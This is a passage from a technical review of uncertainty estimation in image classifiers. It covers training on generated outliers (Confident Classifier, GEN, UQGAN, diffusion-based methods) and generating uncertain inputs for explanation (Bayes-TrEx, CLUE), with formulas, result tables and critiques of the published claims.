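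*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) reports that accuracy on chest X-rays and skin lesions rises when the most uncertain predictions are removed. This helps decide which cases a doctor should check. But it is evidence about how well the uncertainty score ranks errors, not about its calibration, because any score that ranks errors better than chance will tend to produce the same result. Each image takes 3.72 seconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

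The most direct comparison of generative and ordinary classifiers is *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta et al., 2025), which trained both kinds from scratch on nine text datasets, using from 128 labelled examples up to the full data. Its detailed calibration results are for film reviews graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. An ordinary classifier with 12 layers was well calibrated at every training set size. A masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words and treats the label as one of them, was as well calibrated only when there was plenty of training data.

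With 6 layers and few examples, the text diffusion classifier had the best classification scores on all nine collections. But its method of removing noise yields only a yes or no for each label, so Kasa and colleagues could not compute its calibration error. They recommend an autoregressive classifier when data are scarce and the probabilities matter. Among the models that did provide probabilities, calibration stayed the same or got worse with more layers.

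## Training a classifier on generated out-of-distribution examples

A density model of a classifier's features measures how familiar an input is without changing the classifier. The alternative is to retrain the classifier to have low confidence on extra examples that belong to none of its classes. Low confidence then indicates an unfamiliar input, without a second model at test time. However, the retrained classifier may make different mistakes from the original, and its confidence does not measure the original's uncertainty.

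### Penalising confidence on outliers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a penalty to the usual training loss. (The same group later proposed the Mahalanobis score.) Their method is known as the Confident Classifier, and they call the new loss the confidence loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{out}}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(U\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

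Here θ is the classifier's parameters, $P_{\text{in}}$ the distribution of the training data, $P_{\text{out}}$ that of outliers, and U the uniform distribution over the K classes. The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong labels. The second is zero if the classifier gives every class the same probability on an outlier, and β sets its weight. With ten classes, predicting 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others on an outlier adds a penalty of 1.85 before weighting by β, and the penalty grows without limit as any of the probabilities approaches zero.

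The result depends on where the outliers lie. Lee and colleagues show this with two classes of points in a plane and 100 outliers. When they scattered the outliers over a square 100 units wide, the network was still overconfident in areas near the data. When they scattered them over a square 40 units wide instead, it was confident only on the data and uncertain in the rest of the large square. More outliers would have helped in the first case, but no sample can fill a space with thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues therefore want outliers close to the data, and expect the uncertainty to spread outwards from there. If the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies, the uncertainty cannot extend indefinitely in a ReLU network, but images occupy a bounded space.

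Real images can serve as outliers in training, but they do not always help a classifier reject other kinds of outlier. Lee and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on SVHN's house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. They set the confidence threshold to accept 95% of the house numbers and measured the share of unfamiliar images the network rejected. Training with the outliers raised that share from 46% to 100% on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs not used in training. They then swapped the roles of SVHN and CIFAR-10. The network rejected almost all house numbers, but the share of LSUN photographs it rejected fell from 14% to 10.5%, apparently because house numbers are too narrow a sample of the images outside CIFAR-10.

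### A GAN that produces outliers near the data

To avoid having to choose a dataset, Lee and colleagues generate the outliers with a GAN, whose objective includes the classifier's penalty:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{P_G}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(U\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\bigl[\log D(x)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{P_G}\bigl[\log(1-D(x))\bigr]$$

$P_G$ is the distribution of the generated images, and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. The last two terms are the ordinary GAN loss, which pushes the generator towards realistic images. The KL term pushes it towards images on which the classifier is uncertain. Balancing the two, the generator should produce images at the edge of the training data. Training alternates between the GAN and the classifier, which learns to be uncertain on the latest generated images.

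Lee and colleagues state that this alternation must converge because it steadily lowers the joint objective, but the discriminator's updates raise that objective, so their argument does not establish convergence.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the classifier rejected 39% of LSUN photographs, up from 14%. The GAN therefore did better than the real house numbers, though the classifier still accepted most of the photographs. With SVHN as the familiar data, the share rejected rose from 46% to 99%. An ordinary GAN, trained to imitate the training data, often helped too, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from flaws in the generated images. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate.

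The KL term is also a questionable way to find the edge of the data. Lee and colleagues justify it by treating the classifier's KL divergence from uniform as an approximation to the log-density of the training data. In the example with two normal distributions, an ordinary classifier's divergence is zero at x = 0, where the density is highest, and about 9.3 at x = 10, where the density is almost zero, so the approximation ranks the two points in the wrong order. Ambiguous images from the middle of the training data can satisfy both parts of the generator's loss, and the classifier learns nothing about unfamiliar inputs from them.

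*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) found a related problem in experiments on simple data. After much tuning, the GAN's samples lay close to the data but covered only part of the boundary. The paper attributes this to the loss, which rewards samples in uncertain regions without requiring them to surround the data. According to Oberdiek and colleagues, *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) had already shown that such a GAN cannot follow the boundary of data that form several clusters, as image classes often do.

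### Outliers on which the classifier is confident

Arguably, the most useful outliers are those that the classifier currently gets most wrong. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) keeps almost the same objective but has the generator maximise it instead of minimising it. Over many rounds, the generator produces images that do not resemble the training data but on which the classifier is confident, and the classifier learns to be uncertain on them.

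For the generator's step they reverse the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,U\bigr)=\log K-H(x)$$

This never exceeds log K, and maximising it is the same as minimising the entropy. The classifier's step keeps the original direction because that direction's gradients push more strongly towards uniform probabilities.

On handwritten characters, Lee and colleagues' GAN produced images that looked like complete letters, while Sricharan and Srivastava's produced well-defined fragments of letters. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and images of house numbers, ImageNet and LSUN as the unfamiliar data, Sricharan and Srivastava report an average AUROC gain of about 12% over Lee and colleagues' method. But their loss does not keep the generator near the data. The generator can produce mostly strange images that no camera would capture, while the classifier remains confident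 on unfamiliar images that are closer to its classes.

### GEN and the amount of evidence

To distinguish a fair coin from an unknown one, which a single probability cannot do, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers Using Generative Models*, use a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities, with one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each class:

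$$\mathrm{Dir}(p\mid\alpha)\;\propto\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k^{\alpha_k-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[p_k]=\frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j\alpha_j}$$

For a coin's probability of heads, parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give an average of one half. With (50, 50), nearly all of the distribution lies close to one half, as it would after many tosses split about evenly between heads and tails. With (1, 1), every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The sum of the parameters measures the amount of evidence, so it should be large for an ambiguous but familiar image and small for an unfamiliar one.

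The method, called GEN, trains the classifier on outliers so that it learns when the evidence should be small. To make an outlier, GEN encodes a training image with a VAE, adds noise to the code, and decodes the result. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) explains how a GAN sets the noise. The generator's loss is lower when one discriminator cannot distinguish the noisy codes from real codes and another can distinguish the decoded images from real images. The outliers should therefore be close to the data in the latent space but distinguishable from real images.

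GEN sets the Dirichlet parameters by noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a network to distinguish real examples from a reference sample. The network in effect learns the ratio of a class's density to the density of the outliers. Stretching the coordinates can change the result of a threshold on p(x), but it doesn't change this ratio, because both densities change by the same factor. However, the ratio is only informative where the generator has produced some outliers.

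Sensoy and colleagues claim that GEN expresses both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Oberdiek and colleagues disagree, arguing that GEN assigns the same type of uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs and to classification errors. A Dirichlet distribution can represent the difference between the two types, as the coin example shows, but the entropy of its average probabilities is 0.69 for both coins, so it can't distinguish them. Whether GEN separates the two types of uncertainty therefore depends on which measure one computes from its output.

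### One yes-or-no output for each class

Oberdiek and colleagues designed UQGAN to give two separate scores, one for class overlap and one for unfamiliar inputs. Its classifier has no softmax. Each class k has its own output $C_k(x)$ between 0 and 1, which answers the question whether x belongs to that class, so all the outputs can be low at once. This is a one-vs-all classifier. For an example of class y, and with equally common classes, the loss on real data is

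$$-\log C_y(x)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log\bigl(1-C_k(x)\bigr)$$

The factor 1/(K − 1) gives the members of a class the same total weight as all the non-members. (For unequal classes, the published loss adds a ratio of class frequencies, which is upside down compared with what the proof needs. The classes in the experiments are about equally common, so this hardly matters.)

An ideal output, trained on unlimited data, equals

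$$C_k(x)=\frac{p(x\mid k)}{p(x\mid k)+p(x\mid \text{not }k)}$$

where the density for "not k" is the average over the other classes. Because the loss gives class k half of the total weight, the output overstates its probability when there are more than two classes. UQGAN corrects this and then applies the class frequencies $\hat p(k)$:

$$\tilde C_k=\frac{C_k}{C_k+(K-1)(1-C_k)},\qquad \hat p(k\mid x)=\frac{\tilde C_k\,\hat p(k)}{\sum_j\tilde C_j\,\hat p(j)}$$

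With five classes, for example, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Oberdiek and colleagues prove that $\hat p(k\mid x)$ converges to the true class probability as the amount of training data grows, if the network can represent that probability and training finds the best solution. The proof also assumes that training uses no generated examples.

The aleatoric score is the entropy of these class probabilities. The epistemic score is one minus their average in-class output:

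$$u(x)=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde C_k(x)\,\hat p(k\mid x)$$

### Three cases with two classes

With two equally common classes, the correction leaves the outputs unchanged, and each class probability is that class's output divided by the sum of the two. For outputs of 0.98 and 0.02, the sum is 1, so the epistemic score is 1 − (0.98² + 0.02²), or about 0.04. The other cases work in the same way:

| Outputs | Class probabilities | Epistemic score | Entropy |
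|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Outputs of 0.05 and 0.05 mean that the input looks like neither class. The epistemic score is high, as it should be, but the entropy is high too, because dividing by the sum makes the class probabilities equal. In experiments on points in a plane, Oberdiek and colleagues found that both rose far from the data. They recommend checking the epistemic score first and ignoring the entropy if that score is high.

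Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are a bigger problem for the claim that the scores separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An ideal one-vs-all classifier gives these outputs at x = 0 in the example with two normal distributions. All the uncertainty there is aleatoric, yet the epistemic score is 0.50.

The formula shows why. On real data alone, the ideal corrected outputs add up to 1, and for equally common classes the epistemic score becomes

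$$u(x)=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(k\mid x)^2$$

This score depends only on the class probabilities. With two classes it equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one class, and it ranks inputs in the same order as the entropy. At x = 10 it would be about four billionths, so low that the point would count as familiar. If the ideal classifier can recognise unfamiliar inputs, that ability must therefore come from the generated examples, which the convergence proof leaves out.

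The two scores together still distinguish the cases in the table, because 0.50 with 0.69 differs from 0.95 with 0.69. But a user who thresholds the epistemic score alone will reject some familiar, ambiguous inputs along with the unfamiliar ones. The plain sum of the corrected outputs would avoid this in the ideal case, since it is 1 for both familiar inputs in the table and 0.1 for the unfamiliar one. Real networks only approximate these outputs, so the sum might not work better in practice.

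### Out-of-class examples from a latent space

UQGAN surrounds each class separately with generated examples, so its generator takes a class label as input. The generator produces "out-of-class" examples, which should be close to the given class but not belong to it, though they may belong to another class. For instance, an image between a cat and a deer can serve as an out-of-class example for cats even if it is a valid image of a deer, because the loss uses it only for the classifier's cat output.

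The generator produces codes for an autoencoder instead of pixels. Oberdiek and colleagues first train the autoencoder, which also receives the class label, to reproduce the training images, and then freeze it. The codes have 32 numbers for MNIST and 128 for the other datasets, so a small generator is enough to produce them. Because every example passes through the decoder, the generator cannot fool the classifier with invisible pixel noise. The drawback is that UQGAN does not learn to handle such noise, and Oberdiek and colleagues say it does not explicitly account for adversarial attacks.

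The GAN is of the Wasserstein type, in which a critic D gives each code a score instead of a probability of being real. The critic learns to score real codes higher than generated ones, with a penalty that limits how steeply its scores can change. For random noise e and class y, the generator produces the code $\tilde z=G(e,y)$, which decodes to the image $\tilde x$, and its loss is

$$-D(\tilde z\mid y)-\lambda_{\text{cl}}\log\bigl(1-C_y(\tilde x)\bigr)+\lambda_R L_R$$

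The first term pulls the code towards real codes of class y, and the second pulls it towards images that the classifier places outside the class. This is the same compromise as in Lee and colleagues' method, but for one class at a time. $L_R$ spreads the codes around the class. For each pair of generated codes, it adds $-\ln(\theta/180^\circ)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them as seen from a real code. Two codes in opposite directions add nothing, two at right angles add 0.69, and two in nearly the same direction add a very large penalty. $L_R$ clearly improved the results on MNIST, but its effect on CIFAR-10 was less clear.

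The classifier's loss then combines real and generated negatives:

$$-\log C_y(x)-\frac{\lambda_{\text{real}}}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log\bigl(1-C_k(x)\bigr)-(1-\lambda_{\text{real}})\log\bigl(1-C_y(\tilde x)\bigr)$$

Training alternates between the classifier and the generator, with five classifier steps for each generator step. The main experiments set $\lambda_{\text{real}}$ to 0.6. Setting it to 0, which removes the real negatives, or to 1, which removes the generated ones, gave much worse results.

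From this loss one can work out what the ideal output becomes. If g(x|k) is the density of the generated examples for class k, and the classes are equally common, then

$$C_k(x)=\frac{p(x\mid k)}{p(x\mid k)+\lambda_{\text{real}}\,p(x\mid\text{not }k)+(1-\lambda_{\text{real}})\,g(x\mid k)}$$

Where generated examples far outnumber real ones, all the outputs approach 0 and the epistemic score approaches 1, as intended. Where neither occurs, the loss does not determine the outputs, which depend on how the network extrapolates. Where two classes overlap equally and the generator produces nothing, both outputs are 1/1.6 = 0.625, and the epistemic score is 0.375. The generated examples reduce the problem with the middle case but do not remove it. Oberdiek and colleagues describe the epistemic uncertainty between two overlapping Gaussians as low. If their network's outputs were near ideal, that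 uncertainty was low only compared with the surroundings.

### What UQGAN detects

Oberdiek and colleagues trained on half the classes of each dataset and used the other half, plus several unrelated datasets, as unfamiliar data. For CIFAR-10, the familiar classes were aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. They reimplemented all the competing methods on the same small networks. Two of these methods estimate disagreement between models. A deep ensemble averages five separately trained networks, and MC-dropout averages 50 runs of one network with half of its units randomly switched off each time. UQGAN can also use dropout.

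In the table, "OOD" is the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images, and "errors" is the AUROC for separating a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions on familiar images.

| Method | CIFAR-10: OOD | CIFAR-10: errors | CIFAR-100: OOD | CIFAR-100: errors | Tiny ImageNet: OOD | Tiny ImageNet: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UQGAN | 86.5% | 84.7% | 80.1% | 73.6% | 79.3% | 71.9% |
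| UQGAN with dropout | 89.6% | 89.2% | 80.8% | 80.4% | 95.0% | 79.2% |
| MSP | 72.5% | 83.3% | 67.7% | 80.7% | 61.5% | 78.6% |
| MC-dropout | 77.6% | 83.9% | 67.8% | 82.6% | 63.4% | 80.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.2% | 85.3% | 74.3% | 82.8% | 67.8% | 81.3% |
| Confident Classifier | 73.3% | 85.1% | 68.7% | 81.1% | 60.0% | 78.7% |
| GEN | 86.0% | 82.9% | 77.4% | 77.8% | 84.7% | 73.4% |

UQGAN and GEN detect unfamiliar images much better than the other methods, while the Confident Classifier is hardly better than MSP. Both UQGAN and GEN generate outliers through an autoencoder's latent space, which may matter more than the form of the output. Plain UQGAN scores only half a point higher than GEN on CIFAR-10 and five points lower on Tiny ImageNet.

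The OOD figures for CIFAR-10 depend heavily on one dataset, SVHN. Its images of house numbers make up 26,032 of the 61,032 unfamiliar images, and UQGAN detects them with an AUROC of 98.5%. The pooled AUROC is an average over the unfamiliar images, so one can recompute it without SVHN from the published results. It falls to about 78% for plain UQGAN, 83% for UQGAN with dropout, and 77% for GEN, but rises to about 74% for MSP. Plain UQGAN's lead over MSP shrinks from 14 points to four.

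Unfamiliar classes from the same dataset are the hardest to detect, and probably the most like what a deployed classifier will encounter. On the held-out classes of CIFAR-10, UQGAN with dropout has an AUROC of 71.3%, compared with 64.5% for MSP. On those of Tiny ImageNet, UQGAN reaches 59.2%, or 62.0% with dropout, and MSP reaches 58.2%. The pooled 95.0% on Tiny ImageNet therefore comes from the images of house numbers, clothes and digits. Even those results are unstable, and the AUROC on the clothes, which are from Fashion-MNIST, is 55.5% without dropout and 95.1% with it.

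Plain UQGAN predicts its own errors less well than MSP does on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC is 73.6%, compared with 82.8% for the deep ensemble. These figures are not perfectly comparable, because each method is tested on the errors of a different classifier, and UQGAN's accuracy is 56.6% while the ensemble's is 62.4%. Still, an ensemble would be better for a user who mainly wants to know which in-distribution images to check.

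Training on the generated examples also improved the classifier's accuracy in most cases. On CIFAR-10, the same one-vs-all network reached 82.8% without them, 87.3% with them, and 90.3% with both the examples and dropout. The examples may help partly by serving as extra training data that sharpens the boundaries between classes.

### How good could the outliers be?

To estimate how much better generated outliers could get, Oberdiek and colleagues trained "oracles" on real images from the unfamiliar datasets they used for testing. One oracle has UQGAN's one-vs-all outputs, and the other is a softmax classifier trained to have maximum entropy on the outliers. On CIFAR-10, the oracles reached pooled OOD AUROCs of 91.4% and 95.4%, respectively, not far above the 89.6% of UQGAN with dropout. On CIFAR-100, they reached 92.9% and 86.2%, compared with about 80% for UQGAN.

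UQGAN sometimes beats the oracles, although Oberdiek and colleagues call them an upper bound. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the outliers, for example, UQGAN reaches 98.5%, compared with 89.5% for the one-vs-all oracle and 96.9% for the softmax oracle. Training on the right outliers evidently does not guarantee the best result.

The most informative oracle results are those on the held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet, 60.2% and 58.6%. Even a perfect generator of those classes would apparently have helped little with this network and training method. The networks classify only about 35% of the familiar test images correctly, so they have little basis for recognising that an image belongs to none of their hundred classes.

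A further experiment on CIFAR-10 tests the separation of the two uncertainties more directly. Oberdiek and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees to sort inputs into correct predictions, errors and unfamiliar images using only each method's uncertainty scores. With plain UQGAN's two scores, the trees identified more of the correct predictions (77% against 70%) and unfamiliar images (66% against 54%) than with GEN's entropy alone, but far fewer of the errors (41% against 65%). The three shares average 61% for UQGAN, and 63% for both UQGAN with dropout and GEN.

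A single entropy score can separate three groups because it has more than two levels. To explain the softmax oracle's strong result, Oberdiek and colleagues suggest that an error usually involves confusion between two classes, whereas an unfamiliar image can cause confusion among all five. Entropy is about 0.69 in the first case and up to 1.61 in the second. When the second model also received the class probabilities, UQGAN with dropout did best, averaging 70% compared with 65% for GEN, but it still recognised fewer than half of its own errors.

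### Outliers from diffusion models

Since 2023, much of the work on generated outliers has used diffusion models trained on large collections of captioned images. Dream-OOD, one of the first of these methods, addresses the difficulty of writing a prompt that describes an image just outside a class. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that Dream-OOD learns to represent the training images in the diffusion model's space of text embeddings. It then samples new embeddings from that space and uses the diffusion model to turn them into photorealistic outliers. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina, 2025) extends the idea to object detection by generating individual unfamiliar objects.

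Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, object that a small change to a text embedding can have an unpredictable effect on the image, and that such changes mostly affect what the image shows, not its style or domain. They change the image itself while the diffusion model is removing the noise. The prompt names one of the familiar classes, so that generation starts near the data. At each step, the method then moves the image in a direction that increases the target classifier's energy:

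$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

Energy retains the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.4, and logits of 12, 11 and 10 give −12.4, although the class probabilities are identical. Gao and colleagues interpret high energy as low likelihood. Ordinary training does not guarantee that high energy means low likelihood, because adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes the energy but not the usual loss. Gao and colleagues also generate images by moving away from the training images in the classifier's feature space, where they measure the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.

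Steps that are too small produce images that are still familiar, and steps that are too large produce outliers that are too easy to recognise. Gao and colleagues therefore mix 25 combinations of step sizes. They generated 23,000 images in total and fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on them, with 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data. The AUROCs below are averages over four unfamiliar datasets, which show plants and animals, places, scenes and textures.

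| Method | OOD AUROC | Accuracy on familiar classes |
|---|---|---|
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | 67.0% | 79.5% |
| MSP, no outliers | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| ReAct, no outliers | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| Dream-OOD | 92.0% | 87.5% |
| BOOD (diffusion) | 92.4% | 87.9% |
| NCIS (diffusion) | 93.3% | 87.2% |
| GOOD, energy score only | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| GOOD, combined score | 96.3% | 87.2% |

The GAN of Lee and colleagues now scores 23 points below simply using MSP, and it lowers accuracy by eight points. It was designed for 32 × 32 pixel images, and the result suggests that it does not transfer to larger photographs. The gains from diffusion models are much smaller than this gap. Dream-OOD is less than half a point ahead of ReAct, which only changes how one computes an existing classifier's score.

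GOOD's lead depends on its combined score as well as its outliers. The score weights energy against feature distance, and GOOD sets this weight by comparing the feature distances of the whole test set with those of familiar images. A deployed classifier that receives one image at a time has no such test set, and the best weight might change with the proportion of unfamiliar images. With the energy score alone, GOOD reaches 92.8%, 3.3 points more than the original classifier with the same score but slightly less than NCIS.

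Diffusion models do not give the best results on every dataset. On textures, GOOD reaches 96.6% even with its combined score, while NPOS, which synthesises outliers in the feature space without producing images, reaches 98.1%. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to Stable Diffusion's difficulty generating images with similar features.

The comparison omits GEN and UQGAN because their published results use images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, different networks and different unfamiliar datasets. It would also be hard to tell how much of any difference was due to the type of generator, since the generators' training data differ too. A GAN trained on the classifier's own data can only recombine what those data contain, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of other images, probably including many plants, landscapes and interiors like those in the tests. For a specialised classifier,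 such as one for tissue slides, a general diffusion model may help much less, and a small generator trained on the slides could still be competitive.

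## Generating inputs about which a classifier is uncertain

A generator can also help explain a classifier without retraining it, by producing images that the classifier labels with low confidence. These images show what kinds of input make the classifier uncertain, even if such inputs are rare in the test set.

### A GAN that takes confidence as an input

Le Coz and colleagues built a GAN whose generator has three inputs: a random noise vector, a class label and an MSP. The target classifier's weights stay frozen. After training, a user can ask for an 8 with an MSP of 0.7, for example.

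The discriminator receives an image, a class label and an MSP, and estimates whether the combination is real. For a real image, the target classifier computes the MSP. For a generated image, the MSP is the value given to the generator as input, which may differ from what the classifier would output. The classifier never processes generated images during training. The generator therefore learns to match the requested MSP only as far as the discriminator can detect a mismatch, so the discriminator must learn roughly which images the classifier is uncertain about.

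Le Coz and colleagues train the generator on MSPs that the classifier produces for random real images. If they instead drew MSPs evenly from the whole range, the discriminator could recognise many fakes by their MSP alone, because low MSPs are rare in real data. However, their method gives the generator few low MSPs to train on, and these are the ones users are most interested in.

A perfectly trained generator, given class y and MSP m, would produce a random sample from the real images of class y whose MSP is m. We could fix a low MSP and vary the noise to get an overview of the images the classifier is uncertain about. We could also fix the noise and lower the MSP to turn one image into a version the classifier is less certain about. This second use only works if the rest of the image stays the same, which the training loss does not reward. If a digit becomes both thinner and more blurred,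 we can't tell from the pair of images which change made the classifier less confident.

### From two moons to MNIST

Le Coz and colleagues first tried the method on the two-moons data, points in a plane that form two interleaving half-circles, one for each class. They added enough noise for the classes to overlap in the middle. Points generated to have a low MSP mostly fell in this overlap, like the real points with a low MSP. The classifier's MSPs on the generated points roughly matched the requested ones, though less closely at low values.

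The MNIST experiments used StyleGAN2 and two versions of the data, one clean and one in which a random half of the images had blur or noise at one of five severity levels. The corruption lowered the classifier's validation accuracy from 98.5% to 93.2% and spread out its MSPs. When the requested MSP was 1, the classifier mostly gave the generated images an MSP close to 1. When it was 0.7, the obtained MSPs varied widely. Overall, requested and obtained MSPs were only somewhat correlated, so a user would have to run the classifier on the generated digits and discard those with the wrong MSP.

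When Le Coz and colleagues lowered the MSP and kept the noise vector fixed, the digits became harder to read. They identified shape, noise and blur as the main sources of uncertainty. They had added noise and blur to the data themselves, so recovering them is some evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it would reveal a cause nobody expected. They also judged the images by eye and did not test whether adding each attribute on its own lowers the MSP.

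Le Coz and colleagues suspect that the match is worse on MNIST because the MSP is less well defined for images, and they suggest an extra loss term to enforce it. The obvious choice would be to run the classifier on each generated image and penalise the gap between the two MSPs. But the generator might then close the gap with pixel changes too small to see, and the images would no longer explain anything. (UQGAN's decoder is meant to prevent a similar problem.)

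### What a low MSP leaves out

Le Coz and colleagues note that the MSP might be miscalibrated and mention recalibration as a possible remedy. Temperature scaling could correct the MSP values, but it never changes the MSP's ranking of images when there are two classes, and usually changes it only a little when there are ten. So the classifier would be least confident about largely the same images.

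The MSP also mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge, and they describe the uncertainty on the two-moons data as mostly aleatoric. The MSP may well be close to 1 far from both moons, as it was at x = 10 in the one-dimensional example, in which case asking for a low MSP would not produce points there. The generator is unlikely to produce such points anyway, because it imitates the training data.

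They also propose giving the generator the full list of class probabilities. This would distinguish an image that could be a 3 or an 8 from one that could be any digit, but it would not separate the two types of uncertainty. Giving the generator two scores, such as the average entropy of an ensemble's members and the disagreement between them, would be more direct.

### Sampling at a chosen confidence

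Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, use the classifier during the search, so they do not need to train a generator on its confidence. They take an ordinary VAE or GAN with generator G and sample latent codes by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the latent space in small random steps and spends most of its time where a chosen density is high. To find images that the classifier assigns to class k with probability $p^*$, they use the density

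$$p(z\mid p^*)\;\propto\;p(z)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(f_k(G(z))-p^*\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $f_k$ is the classifier's probability for class k. The first factor favours typical codes, and the second favours images with the right confidence. With σ = 0.05, as in the experiments, missing the target by 0.1 reduces the density by a factor of about 7, and missing it by 0.2 reduces it by a factor of about 3,000.

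Booth and colleagues' sampling method came much closer to the target confidence than the MSP-conditioned GAN did. For MNIST images meant to be halfway between 1 and 7, the classifier's probabilities for the two digits both averaged 0.49, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03. The method found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits, while the 10,000 test images contained only 12 ambiguous ones, covering ten pairs. But each sampling step took 1.18 seconds, so the usual 2,000 steps took about 40 minutes per target, whereas a trained MSP-conditioned GAN generates each image in one pass.

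These ambiguous images came from a VAE. The search rarely succeeded with a GAN, whose images are sharper. To find out why, Booth and colleagues trained a second classifier to be undecided between each digit and the next, and the same GAN then produced ambiguous images for all ten pairs. They conclude that the original classifier is rarely undecided about sharp digits. This may also partly explain why Le Coz and colleagues' GAN had difficulty producing digits with an MSP of 0.7.

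A classifier's uncertainty about a generated image can be a poor guide to whether people find the image ambiguous. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to guide a diffusion model towards digits on the boundary between two classes, and showed 19,943 of them to 246 people. Viewers gave differing answers for more than half of the images. But for VGG, one of the five classifiers tested, the rank correlation between the entropy of its predictions and that of the human answers was only 0.08. The correlation is probably low partly because the images were selected to be near a boundary, which narrows the range of entropies. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned VGG on the human answers, the correlation on validation images was 0.74.

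### Counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations

A user who wants to know why the classifier is uncertain about a particular real image can search for a similar image about which it is certain. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, introduced this approach as counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations (CLUE). A counterfactual here is a version of the input with a property changed, in this case the classifier's uncertainty, and the rest kept as close as possible. CLUE searches the latent space of a VAE with decoder μ for the code z that minimises

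$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\mathcal{H}\bigl(y\mid\mu(z)\bigr)+\lambda_x\lVert\mu(z)-x_0\rVert_1$$

The first term is the classifier's uncertainty about the decoded image, and the second is the total change in pixel values from the original $x_0$. (The general version can also penalise a change in the prediction.) The search starts from the VAE's code for $x_0$ and follows the gradient for at most 35 steps. The difference between the result and $x_0$ shows which parts of the image had to change.

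The weight $\lambda_x$ determines how large a change is worthwhile. With $\lambda_x=0.03$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, changing one pixel from black to white adds a penalty of 0.03. Removing a tie between two classes lowers the entropy by at most 0.69, which can offset the penalty for a total change equivalent to switching about 23 pixels from black to white.

Antorán and colleagues search the latent space because following the gradient of the uncertainty in pixel space tends to add what looks like noise to the image. Their classifiers are Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights, so CLUE can explain aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty or both.

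To test whether CLUE removes real causes of uncertainty, Antorán and colleagues trained a separate generative model on real data and treated it as the truth. They trained the classifier and the VAE on samples from this model, so they could calculate how uncertain the label of any input really was. They scored each method from 0 (best) to 1 on how much uncertainty it removed and how little it changed the input. On MNIST, CLUE scored 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty, compared with 0.50 for a method that replaces selected pixels and 0.68 for a single gradient step. On LSAT, which has only four features, the replacement method did better, scoring 0.51 to CLUE's 0.64.

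### What the user study measured

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE helps people predict a classifier's uncertainty. They showed participants one input on which the classifier was uncertain and one on which it was certain, then asked whether it would be certain on a third. The participants were four groups of ten machine-learning graduate students, and each student answered 18 questions. The groups differed in how the certain example was chosen. Accuracy was 82.2% with CLUE, 62.2% with real examples matched by other participants, 61.7% with random examples and 52.8% with examples from a single gradient step.

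CLUE's advantage is large, but the study used short tables of personal attributes from LSAT and COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. The study is therefore weak evidence that people could learn as much from changes in a photograph. The participants also predicted the classifier's uncertainty, which is a different task from predicting its errors.

The VAE can make explanations misleading. When Antorán and colleagues encoded and decoded uncertain digits with a small VAE, the classifier became much more certain before any search. In such cases, the apparent explanation consists partly of details that the VAE cannot reproduce. Larger VAEs reduced the problem. A simple check would be to compare the counterfactual with both the original and the VAE's reconstruction of it.

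### Several explanations, and faster ones

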